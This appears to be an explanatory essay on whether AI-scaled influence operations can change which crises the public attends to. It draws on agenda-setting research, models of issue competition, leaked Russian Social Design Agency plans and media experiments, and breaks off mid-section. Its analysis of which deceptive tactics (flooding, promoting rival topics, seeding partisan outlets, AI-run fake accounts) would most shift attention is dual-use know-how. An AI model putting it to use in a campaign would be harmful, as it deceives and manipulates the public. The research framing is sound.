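# Can AI-scaled influence operations change which crises the public attends to?

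## What issue salience is and what an operation would have to change

An influence operation is a coordinated and usually deceptive campaign to affect what a public sees, discusses or believes. Governments, parties and the firms they hire run such campaigns, now mostly online, through fake accounts, imitation news sites, paid advertisements and friendly public figures. Researchers usually ask whether a campaign changed anyone's opinion, but they can also ask whether it changed what people were thinking about. People keep track of only a few public problems at once, so a campaign that moved their attention from one war, disaster or epidemic to another could matter even if nobody changed their mind about either. Generative AI, which produces text, images and video on request at very low cost, makes this question more pressing because a small team can now publish as much as a large newsroom.

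Russia's war against Ukraine is a clear example. Ukraine fights with weapons and money from other countries, and Russia gains if voters there think less about Ukraine and more about the Middle East or prices at home, even if they like Russia no better. In October 2025, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that Russia was "taking advantage" of the attention going to the Middle East and to domestic issues (The Moscow Times, 2025). By March 2026, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Tehran to Donbas* (2026) described the world's attention as having "snapped" away from Eastern Europe. Zelensky has also accused the Kremlin of wanting to escalate the Middle East conflict to draw attention away from Ukraine, according to 112.ua's *Zelenskyy Accuses Kremlin of Plotting Middle East Escalation*, though this is a claim by one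 side in the war about the other.

Russia gained from the Iran war, but that alone is little evidence that public attention shifted away from Ukraine, because a government can redirect weapons shipments without any change in what its voters attend to. Graham's *The Iran War Is a Boon for Russia. Putin Should Still Worry* traced the early benefits to higher oil revenues, demand for products such as fertiliser, and the prospect of air defences going to the Middle East instead of Ukraine. When Zelensky criticised American priorities in November 2026, he was talking about late Patriot missiles (Gulf News, *Zelensky questions Trump-Putin friendship, warns US focus is on Middle East*).

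There is better evidence that people working for the Kremlin have deliberately tried to shift public attention. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent quoted internal papers of the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm that, by the agent's account, works under the direction of Russia's presidential administration. One planning paper, "The Good Old U.S.A. Project", set the goal of persuading Americans that their country should work on "its domestic issues instead of wasting money in Ukraine". This goal combines a change in salience, getting Americans to think about domestic problems, with a change in opinion, getting them to regard aid to Ukraine as a waste.

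### Salience, opinion, framing and priming

Issue salience is how much attention and importance people give an issue, as distinct from their opinion on it. A voter can hold a firm view on immigration but rarely think about it.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, immigration became less salient in most of the European countries surveyed, but attitudes toward immigrants changed little. *Public Attitudes to Immigration in the Aftermath of Covid-19* (Dennison et al., 2023) used Eurobarometer polls from 28 countries, in which respondents pick the two most important issues facing their country from a list of about 14. The share picking immigration fell in most countries, and by more than the existing downward trend would predict. Feelings about immigrants from other EU countries did not change significantly, and feelings about immigrants from outside the EU became only slightly more negative. In weekly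 American surveys in the first half of 2020, preferences also barely moved. The pandemic reduced migration, so some of the drop in salience may reflect lower migration rather than public attention shifting to the pandemic.

Salience and opinion can also move together. In the *Beyond Changing Minds* survey experiment, arguments for expanding legal immigration made the issue more important to people who already favoured immigration and also raised support for pro-immigration policies. Researchers who measure only one of the two changes cannot tell which of them caused a political effect.

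Framing is how someone presents an issue, such as describing the war in Ukraine as the defence of Europe or as a bill for taxpayers. Priming occurs when an issue on people's minds becomes the standard by which they judge their leaders, so that after a month of news about the border, voters judge a president on the border. Moy, Tewksbury and Rinke (2016), in *Agenda-setting, priming, and framing*, discuss both alongside agenda-setting, the process by which coverage of an issue raises its salience with the public. Scheufele (2000) argued against combining all three into one theory because framing rests on different premises. Agenda-setting and priming depend on how readily an issue comes to mind, whereas framing depends on how people interpret it.

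CEPA's *We're Winning, Say Russia's Fake News Manufacturers* describes a comment that the Social Design Agency invented, in which an American woman argues that Israel and Ukraine are wasting US taxpayers' money. The comment may turn a reader against aid, but it also reminds the reader of the war in Ukraine. Hostile comments about the war are therefore poorly suited to an operation that aims to make Americans forget it.

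### Measuring salience

The standard measure of issue salience is the most-important-problem question, worded in American surveys as "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The words "this country" make respondents less likely to name a foreign war. Wording affects answers about other issues too. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) found that a new version of the question revealed more concern about global warming and the environment.

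A deeper difficulty is that the question mixes two things, as Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, showed with a simple model. Each person gives every issue a weight, which is its importance to that person. Each issue is also more or less of a problem, depending on the distance between what the person wants and what the person is getting. The survey answer is the issue for which the product is largest:

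most important problem = the issue with the highest (importance × problem)

Suppose a woman gives Ukraine a weight of 0.5 and a gap of 4, and inflation a weight of 0.3 and a gap of 6. The products are 2.0 and 1.8, so she names Ukraine. Then prices rise and the inflation gap grows to 8, which raises its product to 2.4, so she names inflation instead. The pollster records one fewer mention of Ukraine, even though it matters to her as much as before and the war is going just as badly.

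Wlezien estimated how much answers to the "most important problem" question vary with conditions rather than with the importance people attach to an issue. For the years 1973 to 2000, he used an index of leading economic indicators to measure economic trouble, and the percentage of Americans who disliked Russia minus the percentage who liked it to measure danger abroad. Together, the two series accounted for about 73% of the variation in economic answers, just under 60% for foreign affairs, and about 68% for everything else. When the economy worsened, mentions of defence fell. Changes in importance can explain at most the remaining variation, and some of that is survey error. The percentages are rough because they rest on at most 28 years of data, and because the Russia series stopped in 1994 and Wlezien used its last value for the years through 2000. Still, the problem has proved hard to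 fix. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*, compared the usual question with one about the most important "issue" and found the answers "strikingly similar".

Answers to open-ended questions are also spread across many issues. In the surveys behind WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, inflation was the most common answer, yet only 6.1% to 7.5% of respondents gave it. If a campaign eliminated a third of the mentions of a foreign war, taking them from 3% of respondents to 2%, two polls of 1,000 people would not reliably detect the drop because it is within sampling error. Asking people to rate each issue separately avoids the forced ranking, but Alexander Kustov and James Dennison, writing for the political science site Good Authority, point out that a respondent can then call everything very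 important.

Share of news coverage measures the media agenda, which ranks issues by how much editors run on them. It doesn't directly measure the public agenda, which ranks issues by their importance to the public. An issue's share can also fall when the amount of coverage doesn't. If a paper runs 20 stories on Ukraine out of 100, then adds 100 stories on Iran, Ukraine's share halves while readers can still find the same 20 stories. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in major Western publications, stories on the strikes on Iran and its retaliation outnumbered stories on Ukraine by more than three to one, but that ratio doesn't show whether coverage of Ukraine fell. Raw counts are better for detecting a fall. In GDELT Project's *Israel Has Largely Displaced Ukraine From Television News*, mentions of Ukraine dropped from hundreds a day to a few dozen. Ukraine lost airtime, but the counts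 don't show whether viewers came to see it as less important.

Share of social media posts has a worse flaw, because it counts an operation's own posts. A firm that publishes a million comments about border crime raises that topic's share even if no real person reads them. Search volume at least requires somebody to type something. Google Trends, the usual source, gives an index from 0 to 100 scaled to the highest point in the chosen period, so it shows ups and downs rather than numbers of people. The index doesn't distinguish idle curiosity from worry, and someone who has followed a war for four years may have little reason to search for it.

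*Political Ideology and Issue Importance* distinguishes contextual salience, the attention an issue gets from important political actors, from individual salience, its importance to particular people. Counts of stories and posts measure only contextual salience. Surveys can measure individual salience, but they have the problems just described.

### The four steps

To change which crisis a public cares about, an operation has to get through four steps:

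1. Production: it makes content and posts it.
2. Exposure: real people see the content.
3. Pick-up: real users, journalists or politicians repeat it.
4. Importance: members of the public come to treat the issue as more or less important than before.

The Social Design Agency's papers touch on each of these steps and show how far apart they are. For production, the firm's target in France and Germany was 1,000 comments per day per country. Leaked files described by CEPA put its total output at 33.9 million comments in the first third of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. That is the firm's own count, which it may have inflated because contractors benefit from reporting high output.

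The planners worried more about exposure. In the exhibits the U.S. Department of Justice published, they warned that social networks treat mass posting of links to little-cited sites as spam and delete the comments. They expected to use up "perishable" accounts. Another plan set a production target of 200 Twitter accounts, four in each American state, and an exposure target of a million subscribers within a year.

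To get its material picked up, the firm kept a list of more than 2,800 influencers in 81 countries. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes an internal report, found in a later leak, on an operation that left severed pig heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. The report ends with a long list of news articles in three languages. Many of the leaked files have no clear author, so the firm's exact role is uncertain, but the press coverage was real, and six people on the ground obtained it without needing a text generator.

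The fourth step appears as a survey target. According to Euromaidan Press' *From Putin's office to your timeline* (2024), the firm wanted the "fear of the future" indicator in German surveys to rise above 50%. This indicator measures general anxiety, not the rank of any one issue. Germans also had reasons for anxiety apart from any comment campaign, so a rise past 50% would not show that the firm had caused it.

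Generative AI directly lowers the cost of producing content. The FBI found at least 27 invoices for translation among the firm's records, with file names that appeared to match headlines on its imitation news sites. Under a manual for its campaign in Ukraine, every article was to get a professional edit, plus ten comments and three teasers to spread it. Current models do this kind of work in many languages for almost nothing, and they also make photorealistic images and video. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, can run accounts and answer people in character.

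Agents may help with exposure too, since accounts that vary their wording and hold conversations are harder to catch as spam. But they do not give people more time to pay attention. If one contractor could already post 280,000 comments a day in early 2024, with whatever help it had from the weaker models of the time, it was probably not limited by a shortage of comments.

### Raising, burying and replacing a topic

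An operation raises an issue's salience when it gets more people to think about the issue and find it important. Euromaidan Press (2024), summarising a Washington Post investigation, describes Kremlin-linked strategists who tried to heighten American concern about border security. Good evidence of success would be that the issue's importance rose more among people who saw the material than among similar people who did not, at a time when events cannot explain the difference. That last condition is hard to meet. Kustov and Dennison think that parties do better by using existing public concerns than by creating new ones, and foreign operators can also use existing concerns. If they push border stories while border crossings are rising, concern about the border will probably go up whatever they post.

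Burying a topic means making fewer people come across it. A government can order its own newspapers to drop a story. Abroad, it has to use indirect methods, such as flooding (posting large amounts of other material so that the topic is harder to find) or mass complaints that get accounts suspended. Success is hard to measure because a topic can go quiet for many reasons. *Agenda Manipulation in a Platformized Attention Economy*, a planned journal collection, suggests using "synthetic controls" to detect missing coverage: researchers combine comparable topics or countries that nobody targeted to estimate how much coverage there should have been, then compare that estimate with the actual coverage. It also suggests auditing search engines to check whether people looking for the topic would still find it. As a sign that such effects are detectable, it cites Vargo and Amazeen's 2021 finding that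 corporate sponsored content can influence later news coverage.

One crisis replaces another in public attention when concern about the first rises and causes concern about the second to fall. The most-important-problem question cannot establish this on its own because it limits how many issues people can name. Anything that raises concern about inflation will therefore tend to push Ukraine down, as in the worked example above. Researchers would need to ask the same people to rate each issue separately before and after the operation. If Ukraine's rank fell but its rating did not, people would have found something more urgent without caring less about Ukraine.

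Researchers would need to separate the operation's effect on attention from the effect of the news. Wars in the Middle East took airtime from Ukraine without the need for an influence operation, so a campaign to draw attention away from Ukraine in the same weeks would have looked successful even if it had no effect. Separating the two would require comparing people who saw the campaign's material with similar people who did not, within those weeks.

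## Agenda-setting theory and the correlational evidence

In 1963 the political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". If Cohen was right, an influence operation that gets its topic into the news can shift public attention without persuading anyone. Researchers have tested the claim for more than fifty years, mostly by comparing the media agenda with the public agenda. The two usually match, but researchers have found it much harder to show why.

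### The Chapel Hill study

The first such comparison came from the 1968 American presidential election. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw studied 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote and so seemed the most open to campaign news. Interviewers asked them for the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, the researchers coded coverage in nine sources that supplied almost all of the town's political news: five newspapers, two news magazines and the evening news on NBC and CBS. They counted major items, such as television stories of at least 45 seconds, separately from minor ones.

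The correlation between the emphasis on each issue and its importance to voters was 0.967 for major items and 0.979 for minor items, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

These correlations are less impressive than they look because they rest on only five issues. Foreign policy made up 10% of major items, law and order 6%, and fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights 2% each. Voters could produce a very high correlation just by naming foreign policy most often, law and order next and the other three much less. In 1968, with a war in Vietnam and riots in American cities, they could have done that for many reasons. The correlation for major items also varied between outlets. It was 0.96 for the New York Times, 0.63 for CBS and 0.30 for both Time and Newsweek.

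McCombs and Shaw also checked whether voters were paying attention only to news about their preferred party. If so, voters' priorities should have matched that news better than the news as a whole. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the news as a whole matched better. However, only 45 respondents leaned towards a candidate, and they were split among three, so some of these correlations rest on very few people.

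Most later comparisons of the two agendas have found correlations of 0.5 or more, but the result depends on the study's design. Geiß (2022) describes this pattern in *A Matter of Perspective?*, drawing on a 2019 meta-analysis by Luo and colleagues. Studies like the Chapel Hill one, which compare many issues at once across a whole population, consistently support agenda-setting. Studies that follow one issue over time, or look at individual people, often find effects that are weaker or appear only under certain conditions.

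Geiß analysed the same German election surveys, from 2009, 2013 and 2017, in 20 ways to see how much the study design affected the results. All 20 analyses supported agenda-setting, though the size of the effect varied a lot, and the effect on individuals was weaker at the later elections. Some of the analyses estimated each person's exposure by weighting every story by its placement, its age and how often the person used the outlet. A badly placed story from eight days before the interview, in an outlet the person used six days a week, counted as 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.86, or about 13% of a full exposure. A newspaper can therefore cover an issue heavily while some of its readers count as barely exposed to it.

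The link is also weak for individuals on social media. *Who Is Affecting Who* compared the media agenda on Twitter with the topics that each of 72,344 users posted about. The correlation averaged 0.20 across users, and was significantly positive for 30.3% of them and negative for 18.3%. Averaging over a population cancels out many personal interests, so media and public agendas can match closely even when most people follow the news agenda only weakly.

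### Who follows whom

A match between coverage and concern has two other possible explanations. Editors may cover what people already care about because they want an audience. Or editors and the public may both respond to the same events, such as a war.

McCombs and Shaw accepted that their correlations did not prove agenda-setting, but they answered both objections. In response to the first, they cited studies showing that journalists and audiences have quite different news values. They added that five of the nine news sources were national and none of the others came from Chapel Hill, so editors were unlikely to be fitting their coverage to the town's voters. This answers the objection only in part, because national editors who followed their readers would still have matched Chapel Hill if its voters had the same interests as readers elsewhere.

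They answered the second by arguing that few voters ever see a candidate in person, so voters rely almost entirely on the media to follow a campaign. That is convincing about where voters get their information, but voters may have learned about Vietnam from the news and judged it important because of what was happening there, not because of how many stories ran. This matters because influence operations can add stories but usually can't cause events such as a war.

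Periods when coverage and events diverged can help separate their effects on public opinion. Funkhouser (1973), in *Trends in Media Coverage of the Issues of the ′60s*, concluded that prominent issues in the news during the 1960s did not necessarily deserve attention when they got it. A companion article, *The Issues of the Sixties* (1973), related coverage to public opinion and to the realities underlying the issues, and challenged the assumption that the media give a useful picture of what is "really" going on. Over the decade, news magazine coverage correlated at 0.78 with answers to the most-important-problem question. If the public followed coverage even when it departed from conditions, events alone cannot explain the correlation. But editors and the public could still have been reacting to the same thing, such as a president's speeches, and there is no objective measure of how much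 coverage an event deserves.

In *Agenda-Setting Research*, Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) reviewed three decades of work and found mixed but mostly positive evidence, with the strongest effects on issues that people do not experience directly, such as foreign policy. Shoppers notice inflation without reading about it, but almost everyone in Ohio learns about the fighting in Donbas only through the media. It should therefore be easier for an operation to change the salience of a distant war than of prices at home. The Social Design Agency planned to turn Americans' attention from Ukraine to "domestic issues". On this evidence, drawing attention to domestic issues would be harder than drawing it away from Ukraine, at least for issues that people meet in their own lives. Border security may be an exception because most Americans live far from the border.

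If coverage drives public concern, earlier coverage should predict later concern better than earlier concern predicts later coverage. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026) describes a test of this by Vu and colleagues, who examined which issues were prominent together in American news and Gallup polls from 2007 to 2011. Six of their nine comparisons suggested that the media led the public, two that the public led the media, and one that each led the other. The review notes that events affecting both the media and the public could still explain the pattern.

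The public seems to lead more often on social media. *Country Image in COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) sorted tweets about China into six topics and tested whether the media's tweets or the public's came first. The public led the media on all six, while the media led the public on every topic except Chinese politics and Chinese foreign affairs. This may hinder an operation that works through the news, but it helps one that poses as the public, because journalists who take their cues from ordinary users can also take them from fake ones.

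### Competition for a small public agenda

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, proposed that agenda-setting is zero-sum. On this view, the public agenda has limited room, so one crisis can gain attention only if another issue loses it. Zhu cited studies that let people name as many important issues as they liked, and on average they named no more than four or five. 24-hour television news increased the volume of coverage, but Zhu saw no reason to think that it gave viewers room for more issues.

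Zhu's model describes how the share of the public that considers an issue most important changes from one period to the next:

change in P = b × Σ(M × Q) − c × Σ(N × P)

Here P is the share of people who name the main issue, and M is the amount of coverage it gets. Q is the share who name a competing issue, and N is that issue's coverage. The sums run over all competing issues, and every quantity on the right comes from the previous period. The first sum represents people who switch to the main issue because of its coverage, and the second represents people who switch away from it because of coverage of other issues. The constants b and c set the strength of these two effects.

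Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of people name Ukraine and 20% name Iran, and that each week the news carries 20 stories on Ukraine and 100 on Iran. Let b and c both be 0.001. In a week, Ukraine gains 0.001 × 20 × 0.20, or 0.4 percentage points, and loses 0.001 × 100 × 0.10, or 1 point. Its share falls from 10% to 9.4% even though coverage of Ukraine has not dropped. If coverage stays at these levels, Ukraine's share keeps falling towards 5%, where its gains and losses balance. An operation could therefore lower the salience of Ukraine without reducing its coverage, as long as it raised coverage of something else and kept it high.

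Zhu tested the model on the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession between June 1990 and April 1991. Zhu measured coverage using the New York Times front page and three evening newscasts, and public concern using 16 polls. Some issues competed with each other, but Zhu also found one-way attraction, in which one issue drew attention to another. Under an earlier version of the model, studies of single issues appeared to have overestimated agenda-setting effects by 30% to 78% because they ignored competition between issues.

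Zhu's test is weaker than the theory. It needed 48 weekly values for public concern, but Zhu had only 16 polls and filled in at least two thirds of the values by drawing straight lines between them. The polls also used the most-important-problem question, which forces issues to compete. *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) later covered a much longer period of the American public agenda, from 1958 to 2020. It found that competition prevailed over the alternatives, according to CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), a summary from the research centre that Zhu directs. Natural experiments on crowding out, in which one real event happens to coincide with another, give cleaner evidence.

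The public agenda has room for only four or five topics, which both helps and hinders an influence operation. If the operation gets its topic onto the agenda, it probably displaces another, but it has to compete for that place with every real event and every politician with a press office.

### Influence between outlets

Few operations can reach a national audience directly, so many depend on intermedia agenda-setting, in which one outlet or platform influences what others cover. McCombs and Shaw had already noticed that their nine news sources agreed closely, and suspected that shared wire services were part of the reason.

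By 2015, the large newspapers no longer clearly set the agenda for other outlets. Vargo and Guo (2017), in *Networks, Big Data, and Intermedia Agenda Setting*, analysed American online news from that year and found that influence ran in many directions, with partisan websites playing a leading role. The New York Times and the Washington Post were more likely to follow online partisan media than to lead them. Vargo and Amazeen found that the influence can also start with sponsored content. Together, the two results suggest that getting a topic onto a partisan site, or paying for its placement, could be a cheap way to get mainstream outlets to cover it.

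Whether the route works depends on what "lead" means. Researchers often use a Granger test, which checks whether the past values of one series help to predict another. For a newspaper and a partisan site, the simplest version is:

newspaper coverage today = a + b × newspaper coverage yesterday + c × partisan coverage yesterday + error

If c is reliably different from zero, the partisan site "Granger-causes" the newspaper's coverage, meaning that the site's earlier coverage helps predict the newspaper's coverage even after accounting for the newspaper's own past. The newspaper might still have covered the same stories if the site had not existed. For example, a partisan blogger can post about a shooting within an hour, while a newspaper reporter makes calls and publishes the next morning. The blogger will appear to lead even if the reporter has never read the blog.

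The same problem affects tests of deliberate distraction. *Framing and Agenda-setting in Russian News* (2018) used a Granger test to show that falls in the Russian stock market were followed by more coverage of the United States in Russian newspapers. The researchers interpret this as editors distracting readers from the economy. But new American sanctions could also explain the pattern, by pushing down Russian shares and then prompting more stories about the United States.

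Sometimes there is no clear leader. *Structural Dependence, Imitation or Herding?* (2026) compared coverage of Ukraine, Gaza and climate summits in a core group of outlets, which included the Washington Post, with coverage in two groups outside the core. The average correlation was 0.38 for one group and 0.27 for the other. Deliberately mismatched issues, such as Ukraine in one series and Gaza in the other, gave slightly negative correlations, so the outlets were tracking the same issues. But the series matched best, on average, at a lag of about one day or less. Either quick copying between outlets or separate reporting of the same event, such as a missile strike, would produce this pattern.

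Randomly timing news coverage would solve the problem, because events could not then determine when the coverage appeared. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* reports such an experiment with 48 mostly small outlets, whose articles increased discussion on Twitter. This makes it more likely that some of the correlations reflect real influence, though the experiment used genuine news organisations, not a network of fake accounts.

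### Ways to change an idea's prominence

Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Paths to Influence*, set out what a coordinated operation can do with these mechanisms. It can want an idea to become more prominent or less prominent, and it can work on that idea directly or work on its competitors. This gives four tactics, and they found an example of each:

| Goal | Work on the idea itself | Work on competing ideas |
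|---|---|---|
| More prominent | Russian trolls posing as Americans pushed divisive messages around the 2016 election | Russian accounts posted fake fact-checks to discredit reports of Ukrainian successes in 2022 |
| Less prominent | Chinese accounts filled the hashtag #GenocideGames with unrelated posts before the Beijing Olympics | Chinese accounts answered a virologist's claim that Covid-19 came from a laboratory by pushing stories of anti-Asian racism |

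They then built an economic model of the choice. Each idea has a strength, which is what it would have without interference plus or minus whatever the operation contributes. Its prominence is its share of the total:

prominence of an idea = its strength ÷ the combined strength of all ideas on the topic

Each unit of effort uses some of the operation's resources, and extra effort brings diminishing returns. Weakening an idea is usually harder than strengthening one. The model therefore predicts that an operation promoting an idea will mostly work on that idea directly, while one trying to suppress an idea may do better by strengthening the alternatives, especially when the unwanted idea is already well known. Linvill and Warren think this explains the Chinese choices, because a single hashtag was narrow enough to flood, whereas the virologist's claim had already reached Fox News and the New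 York Times.

The equation also shows why it is hard to draw attention away from big crises. Suppose a war has a strength of 50 on an agenda with a total strength of 100, and an operation adds 10 to another issue. The war's prominence falls from 50% to about 45%. If the war had a strength of 5 on an agenda with a total of 10, the same operation would cut its prominence from 50% to 25%. These numbers are invented, but in the model the same effort generally has less effect when the total is larger.

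Linvill and Warren's model describes ideas that compete within one topic, such as different accounts of where Covid-19 came from, so applying it to competition between whole crises is an extension. Because the model defines prominence as a share, one idea can gain only if others lose, which is an assumption, not a tested result. Linvill and Warren also did not estimate the model from data. Their four cases show which tactics the operators chose, but not whether those tactics changed how much attention the public paid to anything.

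They argue that prominence depends mainly on the share of messages that the relevant people actually view, not on how many messages someone posts. Platforms rarely publish views in enough detail to calculate this share, so most researchers count posts, shares and reactions instead.

### Posts, views and pick-up

Post counts and view counts can diverge widely. Suppose people post about only two topics. One is a crisis, which draws 10,000 posts averaging 500 views each. An influence operation promotes the other with 100,000 posts averaging 5 views each.

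The operation now has 91% of the posts (100,000 of 110,000) but only 9% of the views (500,000, compared with 5 million for the crisis). A researcher who counted posts would conclude that the operation had taken over the conversation, even though most of what people saw was still about the crisis. The operation would need a million posts of the same kind to match the crisis in views.

Suppose a large outlet notices the operation's topic and runs one story on it, which gets 2 million views. That is four times as many views as all 100,000 posts combined. If the story replaces one about the crisis that would have had the same audience, coverage of the crisis also loses 2 million views.

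| Invented scenario | Views of the crisis | Views of the operation's topic | Operation's topic as share of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts only | 5,000,000 | 500,000 | 9% |
| One outlet adds a story | 5,000,000 | 2,500,000 | 33% |
| The story replaces one on the crisis | 3,000,000 | 2,500,000 | 45% |

Even the 9% may be too high. If four fifths of the operation's views came from its own fake accounts, only 100,000 would be real, and its share before any pick-up would be about 2%.

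Averages also hide how unequal attention is. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of several platforms and found that a small fraction of content consistently gets a very large share of engagement. Pages with few followers sometimes outperform established outlets when their posts fit an emotional story or a group's identity. An operation whose posts average 5 views may have thousands of posts that nobody saw and one that did fairly well.

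### Whether cheap content should matter

That inequality is the best theoretical reason to expect cheap content to affect issue salience. AI lowers the cost of producing posts, so an operation can publish many more of them. Suppose each post has a one-in-a-million chance of being picked up by a large outlet. With 100,000 posts, the chance of at least one pick-up is about 10%. With a million posts, it is 63%. The operation can succeed even if most of its posts fail, and it doesn't need to know in advance which will do well. Once a topic gets into the news, other outlets may follow, and because people keep only four or five issues in mind, another issue may drop out. If that issue is a distant crisis, people will have little direct experience to remind them of it.

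The calculation's weakest point is probably its assumption that each message succeeds or fails independently. A million versions of one dull message can all fail for the same reason, and a platform that detects the network can remove them all at once. AI may help operators vary their messages, but they would still need to find something that journalists and real users want to repeat.

Winning the public's attention once may not be enough either. In Zhu's model, a competing issue keeps drawing people away only while its coverage continues, and Di Marco and colleagues report that spikes in online attention usually last a few hours or days. An operation might therefore have to keep inventing new stories to compete with a war, which produces new events every week.

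Everyone else can produce cheap content too. If governments, advertisers, activists and spammers all post ten times as much, then in Linvill and Warren's model the total strength rises and each operation's extra effort gains it a smaller share than before. The model predicts that operators will do more when inputs get cheaper, but also that those who want a large effect will shift towards higher-quality inputs, such as original media and human-curated content, because returns to quantity fall off faster.

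According to agenda-setting theory, an influence operation could plausibly change which crises people attend to, but only if journalists and large accounts repeat its material. Posting more helps only if it makes that repetition more likely. Researchers could test whether it does by counting how many times real journalists and large accounts repeat an operation's material per 100,000 posts, before and after its operators start using AI. If that rate falls in proportion to the growth in output, the extra posts have not increased the total amount of repetition.

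## Randomised experiments on news coverage and issue attention

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign who sees a story or which week it runs, so real-world events can't explain the result the way they might explain a correlation. Bartels (1993), in *Messages received*, thought that laboratory experiments had given the most convincing evidence of media effects until then, but that their results might not hold outside the laboratory. Researchers have since run experiments on real news sites and across all of American Twitter, and two teams have tested news outlets they made up.

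### Altered newscasts

*Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982) reports two experiments in which residents of New Haven, Connecticut, watched edited television news. The first, in November 1980, had 28 participants, and the second, in February 1981, had 44. The researchers recruited them through classified advertisements and paid them $20 each. On the first day, participants rated the importance of eight national problems. Over the next four days, they came to a converted office at Yale to watch what they believed was the previous evening's network newscast. The researchers had cut some stories and added others from a television archive. On the sixth day, 24 hours after the last broadcast, participants rated the problems again.

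In the first experiment, one group saw about 18 minutes of stories on weaknesses in American defences over the week, and the control group saw none. Each person's score for a problem, from 4 to 20, added up four answers: how important it was, whether the government should do more about it, how much the person cared about it, and how much they talked about it. The researchers used the first-day scores to predict the last-day scores, then compared the actual scores with the predictions. On defence, people who had seen the stories ended 0.90 points above the prediction and the control group 0.79 points below, a gap of about 1.7 points. Defence rose from sixth to second place among the eight problems in the first group and kept its place in the control group.

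The second experiment had three groups, which saw extra stories on defence, pollution and inflation respectively. Pollution rose from fifth to second place among people who saw the pollution stories, and defence rose from sixth to fourth among those who saw the defence stories. The inflation stories had no detectable effect. Participants already rated inflation at 18.5 out of 20 on average at the start of the week, so the score had little room to rise. An operation that pushes inflation when the public is already worried about prices would probably add little to that concern for the same reason.

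Participants in the first experiment rated each problem separately, so their ratings also offer a limited test of crowding out, in which attention to one issue falls because another has taken it. Five of the seven other problems, including pollution and energy, ended with lower ratings in the defence group than in the control group. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with 28 participants, only a very large difference would have been.

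The samples are even weaker than their size suggests, because Iyengar and colleagues randomised viewing sessions of five to ten people, not individuals. People in a session sometimes chatted during the news, so one talkative viewer who was worried about the Soviet Union could have shifted several people's scores. The researchers also asked participants not to watch network news at home that week, so the altered broadcasts were the only network news they were supposed to see. Few influence operations have that much control over what people watch.

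People who remembered more of the stories did not raise their importance ratings more, so a story doesn't have to be remembered to make an issue seem important. In the second experiment, viewers who noted more objections to the stories raised their ratings less (a correlation of −0.40), and people who knew more about politics objected more. The evidence on objections is only correlational, since they were not assigned at random. If objecting does weaken the effect, an operation would most affect people who know little about politics, though they may also be the least likely to come across political content.

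The altered newscasts also produced priming, meaning that viewers gave more weight to the issue covered when they judged the president. In the second experiment, ratings of Jimmy Carter's record on defence correlated with ratings of his overall performance at 0.88 among people who had seen the defence stories and 0.53 among the others. An influence operation might therefore hurt or help a leader by changing which crisis voters have in mind, even if their view of how the leader handled each crisis stays the same.

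### Feeds, rankings and a change of channel

*Agenda Setting through Social Media* (Feezell, 2018) reports a longitudinal experiment on Facebook. Participants who saw political news there came to rate the issues in it as more important than did participants who saw none. The effect was strongest among people with little interest in politics, which fits the New Haven result. Facebook also makes such people easier to reach, because they can come across a story in a feed without choosing to read the news. The stories came from mainstream outlets, though, so the experiment doesn't show that fake ones would work as well.

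David Broockman and Joshua Kalla changed a much larger part of people's news. In September 2020 they paid regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week. Afterwards, these viewers were about 11 percentage points less likely than a control group to say that it was more important for the president to focus on containing violent protesters than on the coronavirus. This is some of the most relevant evidence on crises, because watching CNN changed which of two crises some viewers put first. But the question forced a choice, so it can't show whether viewers worried more about the virus, less about the protests, or both. CNN and Fox also differed in their facts, slant and choice of subjects, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. The change also took hours of viewing a week, which the researchers had to pay for.

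News coverage may affect which issues people consider important even if they don't see it. *Agenda Cueing Effects of News and Social Media* (2018) tested the effect of merely learning that an issue had received a lot of attention. Attention from news organisations raised the perceived importance of five of the six issues tested, and attention from Twitter users raised that of four. For gun control, both effects were comparable to the strongest in Iyengar and Kinder's newscast experiments.

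Santia, Pingree and colleagues (2022), in *Agenda Setting by News and by the Audience in a News Portal*, found something similar on a news site they built. For 12 days, they randomly varied how many stories participants saw on three topics, and separately changed the position of stories on two other topics in a "trending" or "recommended" list. Both changes affected which issues participants found important, regardless of party. Oddly, a list that emphasised racism against Black people made immigration more important to participants, especially Republicans. An operation that promotes one issue may therefore increase the importance people give to another issue that it never mentioned.

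These two studies give the best experimental reason to think that the volume of posts alone could matter. Posts that nobody reads might still raise an issue's salience if they push it up a ranking that people see. However, the researchers set the rankings themselves, whereas an operation would have to get its fake accounts past whatever filters the platform uses when calculating trends.

### Thirty-five national experiments

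Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White treated the whole United States as their laboratory in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*. They spent three years negotiating with news outlets and doing trial runs, then ran 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016, each of which worked like this:

1. The researchers chose one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate, jobs or water.
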